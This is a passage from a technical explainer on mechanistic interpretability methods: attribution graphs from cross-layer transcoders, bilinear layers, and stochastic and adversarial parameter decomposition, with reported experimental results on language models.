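| Edge weight | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6 |
| Edge | 1.4 | −1.2 |

The feature raises the word's score from token 1 and lowers it from token 2. A factorisation would give the two tokens the same coefficients if their vectors were identical, but the graph has a separate edge for each token. Likewise, the two uses of "bat" discussed earlier can have different edges to later tokens.

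A feature's effect on an output can also change sign depending on whether an intermediate feature is active. Suppose s connects directly to the output with a weight of 1 and to a feature u with a weight of 2, and u connects to the output with a weight of −1. Each unit of s then adds 1 to the output when u is inactive, but changes it by 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1 when u is active.

A graph from an 18-layer language model shows one group of features with opposite effects on two words. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model answered "basketball" with 65% probability. The features for basketball had positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

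The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by changing features in that model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features handled the last digits and another handled the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. But reversing those for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if the last digits were 6 and 6, so the separation between the two pathways was clearer than the arithmetic within them.

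*circuit-tracer*, a Python library, builds these graphs from existing transcoders and lets users change features and observe the effect on the output.

### How closely the replacement matches the model

The error nodes make the graph reproduce the model's output exactly on the prompt it was built for, however poor the transcoder is. A harder test is to remove the error nodes and replace every MLP with the transcoder. When Ameisen and colleagues did this to the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on about 50% of prompts. They used only prompts on which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

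| Model | Features | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

The errors also affect the graphs. In one example, 61% of the influence on the output came from the input tokens and the rest came from error nodes. With separate transcoders at each layer, only 37% came from the tokens. On a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show what had triggered the model's refusal.

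A transcoder could reconstruct the model's outputs perfectly and still compute them differently from the model. The cross-layer design sometimes makes this problem worse. On a prompt about capitals, the per-layer graph contained features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph omitted these steps because an early feature wrote directly to the later layers. If the model does build up its answer gradually, the cross-layer graph is easier to read but shows the wrong mechanism.

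Changing a feature in both the frozen replacement and the original model, then comparing the effects, gives more direct evidence. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. The graphs ranked effects better than they predicted their size. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature.

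Freezing attention leaves out another part of the computation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not that attention selected it because the word before it was also "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed the model copying the letter B but not how it had identified 1945 as correct. A graph can therefore show that a feature has different effects at two tokens without explaining the attention that caused the difference.

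A graph also describes the computation for only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each prompt used more specific features, and larger transcoders had even more specific ones. Readers can group related features by hand, but this is slow, and the groups may differ from prompt to prompt.

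### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

A transcoder feature always writes in one direction. A sparse mixture of linear transforms uses small matrices as its units instead:

ŷ = Σᵢ gᵢ(x)Tᵢx

Each gate gᵢ(x) is zero for most inputs, and the matrix Tᵢ determines what the layer does when the gate is open. For example, one matrix can rotate a pair of channels by 90 degrees, turning (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁). A transcoder could do this with four ReLU features, one for each sign of each channel.

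This form can describe a channel whose role depends on context. Suppose the gate for T₁ is open at one position and the gate for T₂ is open at another, both with a value of 1. If T₁ multiplies the ear channel by 1 and T₂ multiplies it by −1, an activation of 4 adds 4 to the output at the first position and subtracts 4 at the second. But the gates depend only on x, so identical vectors open the same gates.

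Barez and colleagues class these mixtures among methods that change the network's basic operations to make it easier to interpret. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, group them with transcoders, because both approximate the step from one set of activations to another by combining simple functions. They object that these functions differ in form from the network's own, which makes it hard to turn the explanation into an edit of the original weights or to predict whether it will hold on different data.

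### Bilinear layers

One way to avoid the approximation is to build the network from layers that are easier to analyse. A bilinear layer multiplies two readings, like the gated channels described earlier, but leaves out the nonlinear function, so channel i computes

(wᵢ · x)(vᵢ · x)

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that any output of such a layer is then a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs:

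output = xᵀQx

The matrix Q comes directly from the weights, and one can always make it symmetric without changing the output. Its entry for channels c and j gives the strength of their interaction. The gradient of the output is 2Qx, so the effect of raising channel c is

2 × Σⱼ Q(c, j)xⱼ

Each row of Q therefore lists the other channels that can strengthen, weaken or reverse a channel's role.

Suppose one channel, n, responds to negation, and another, s, is positive for bad words and negative for good ones. If Q has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere, the output is 2ns. Negation alone gives 0, negation with a bad word gives 2, and negation with a good word gives −2. The gradient with respect to n is 2s, so its sign depends on whether the other word is good or bad.

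Q also has an eigendecomposition, which rewrites the output as a sum of squares:

output = Σᵢ λᵢ(qᵢ · x)²

In the example, the two terms are (n + s)²/2 and −(n − s)²/2, which cancel when only one channel is active. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a reader needs only their terms.

Pearce and colleagues found a real circuit of this kind in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. It promoted positive words only when a negation such as "not" and a feature that promoted negative words were both present. The two largest eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66, and their terms alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the output feature's activation, or 0.76 where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues chose this circuit as a clear example, but across three language models, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 with most output features, counting only the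 places where each feature was active.

The method also recovered a known rule from the weights of an image classifier, which had learned to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. One eigenvector captured this rule because the image's similarity to it is squared, so positive and negative matches count equally.

Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers reach the same loss as standard gated layers in the same training time, and a slightly higher loss on the same amount of data. The analysis needs meaningful output directions to start from. In deep models, these usually come from SAEs, which brings back some of the dependence on data that the method was meant to avoid. The eigenvectors must also be orthogonal, as in PCA. Existing models with other nonlinear functions would have to change before the method could apply to them.

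### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition works on the original network without changing its architecture. It writes a weight matrix M as a sum of simple components:

M ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each component reads along v_c and writes along u_c. There can be more components than the weight matrix has rows or columns, as superposition may require. A channel can belong to several components, and the method tries to identify which of them the network needs for each input.

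An early version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), made each component as large as the whole network. The user also had to guess how many components were active at once, and APD used gradients to choose which ones. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the large components with the simple ones above, and removed components at random instead of using gradients.

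Their method, SPD, trains a small function for each component that predicts its causal importance, g_c(x), between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the component by a mask:

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x))r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays in full. One with an importance of 0 may stay, shrink or disappear, and the output should remain the same in every case. For N weights in total, the loss is

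loss = (1/N)‖M − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ‖² + β₁D + β₂D₁ + β₃ Σ_c g_c(x)ᵖ

The first term, added up over all the matrices, makes the components sum to the original weights. D measures how much masking changes the network's output, and D₁ measures the same change when only one layer is masked at a time. The last term pushes the importances towards zero, so that a component counts as important only if removing it changes the output.

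Random masks matter because components can cancel. Suppose two components contribute 3 and −3 to an output. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all supposedly unimportant components at once would discard them. With random masks, one may stay at full strength while the other shrinks by half, which changes the output by 1.5. SPD therefore has to treat both as important.

### Tests on networks with known mechanisms

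Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey first tried SPD on a network like the one Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition, with five features in two channels. SPD started with 20 components and kept five, one for each feature. The components' directions matched the true ones almost perfectly, and their lengths were 99.3% of the true lengths on average. APD's components were about 10% too short.

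They then inserted a layer that copied the two channels. A transcoder can keep dividing such a layer into more specific features as its dictionary grows. SPD found two components for this layer, the smallest number that can sum to the copying matrix, whereas APD failed on this network.

In a harder test, 50 channels had to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x). SPD divided the matrix that reads the inputs into 100 components, one for each function, and these used almost the same channels as the original network. It divided the matrix that writes the outputs into 50 components that were active together, whereas APD had found 100 mechanisms there. The researchers consider SPD's answer more accurate because it reproduced the network's computation more cleanly, but it was not independently known whether this second matrix contained one mechanism or 100.

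SPD also worked when the functions spanned two or three layers. In the two-layer case, the channels' contributions were slightly too large, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

The results depended on β₃, the weight of the importance penalty. When it was too small, a single input used many components. When it was too large, SPD split the output matrix into about 100 parts, the importances fell well below 1, and the reconstruction became worse. A researcher can recognise the right setting in a toy network by comparing the components with the known mechanisms, but a language model's mechanisms are not known in advance.

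### Parameter decomposition in a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) applied a revised method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD uses random masks and also searches for the masks that damage the output most. It predicts each component's importance with a transformer that receives activations from every layer, so different components can be important at a given layer for two tokens with identical vectors there.

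A further change deals with components that have more than one role. Suppose two mechanisms write to the same channel, one when it sees a dog and the other when it sees a car. They share the write direction u, so

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

and one component can contain both. If dogs and cars never occur together, the basic importance penalty is the same whether the mechanisms are merged or separate. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows faster than a component's frequency of use. For a component with an importance of 1 at n positions and 0 elsewhere, it is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). With eight dog positions and eight car positions, the merged component costs about 65, while two separate ones cost about 51 in total. Bushnaq and colleagues added this penalty after noticing that some components took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether their reading was positive or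 negative.

VPD divided the model's 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert between tokens and vectors, into components, about 10,000 of which were in use. The model needed an average of 205 of these per token across all layers. The table shows the model's prediction loss with different sets of components. The last column gives the share of its training computation that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

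| Components used | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones masked at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Loss falls slowly late in training, so the small increase from 2.71 to 2.94 returns the model to the loss it had after 12% of its training computation. Together, the components marked as unimportant evidently still help reduce the loss.

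Deliberately chosen masks caused much larger failures. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. All these masks affected only components that were supposed to be at least partly removable. Complete resistance to such masks may be unrealistic, because a search can combine many tiny effects that would never matter in practice. But it is not known how much resistance is enough, and Bushnaq and colleagues think that much more is achievable.

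They also compared VPD with transcoders that replaced all four MLPs. For a given number of active units, VPD increased the prediction loss less, whether they counted units per matrix, units per MLP or total parameters. However, VPD is trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer's output. When both were trained for the same objective, VPD's advantage disappeared, although it performed better than the transcoders when the test differed from the training objective.

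VPD had a clearer advantage in avoiding feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary's size. The masks explain this difference, because if VPD divided one mechanism into many special cases, the masks could randomly restore those it marked as unimportant and distort the output.

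### Attention, circuits and edits

Parameter decomposition also applies to the attention weights that attribution graphs freeze. An attention score depends on a query from the current token, x, and a key from an earlier token, x′. Apart from a scaling constant, each pair of query component c and key component j contributes

(v_c · x)(u_cᵀRu_j)(v_j · x′)

where R depends on the distance between the tokens. The same two readings can therefore increase attention at one distance and reduce it at another. One such pair had a strong positive effect at short distances and a weak or negative one further away. Removing the pair's query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, and the pair acted across several attention heads. Studying each head separately would have divided this mechanism into pieces.

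Components can form attribution graphs too. For a prompt in which the model had to close an angle bracket, a simplified graph contained 14 components. Removing one important component lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Like graphs built from transcoders, these graphs use gradients, which can underestimate an effect, and they cannot reproduce the output without the original model.

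Bushnaq and colleagues tested editing by changing one component's output so that the model completed typed faces such as ":)" with the letter "o". They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small change to the weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA gave a better balance between the intended change and side effects. With 10 examples, LoRA still did better than the edit on nearby text but worse on text in general. The researchers chose this task because a few components were dedicated to it, so it is a favourable case for VPD.

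VPD still takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to its settings. It has five loss terms to balance, and Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that their choices are the best. Each component belongs to one matrix, so finding a mechanism that spans several matrices requires a separate grouping step, which the researchers did not tune carefully. Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of compute to train, but Ameisen and colleagues have used them on a commercial model. The largest published test of VPD is still on this 67-million-parameter network.
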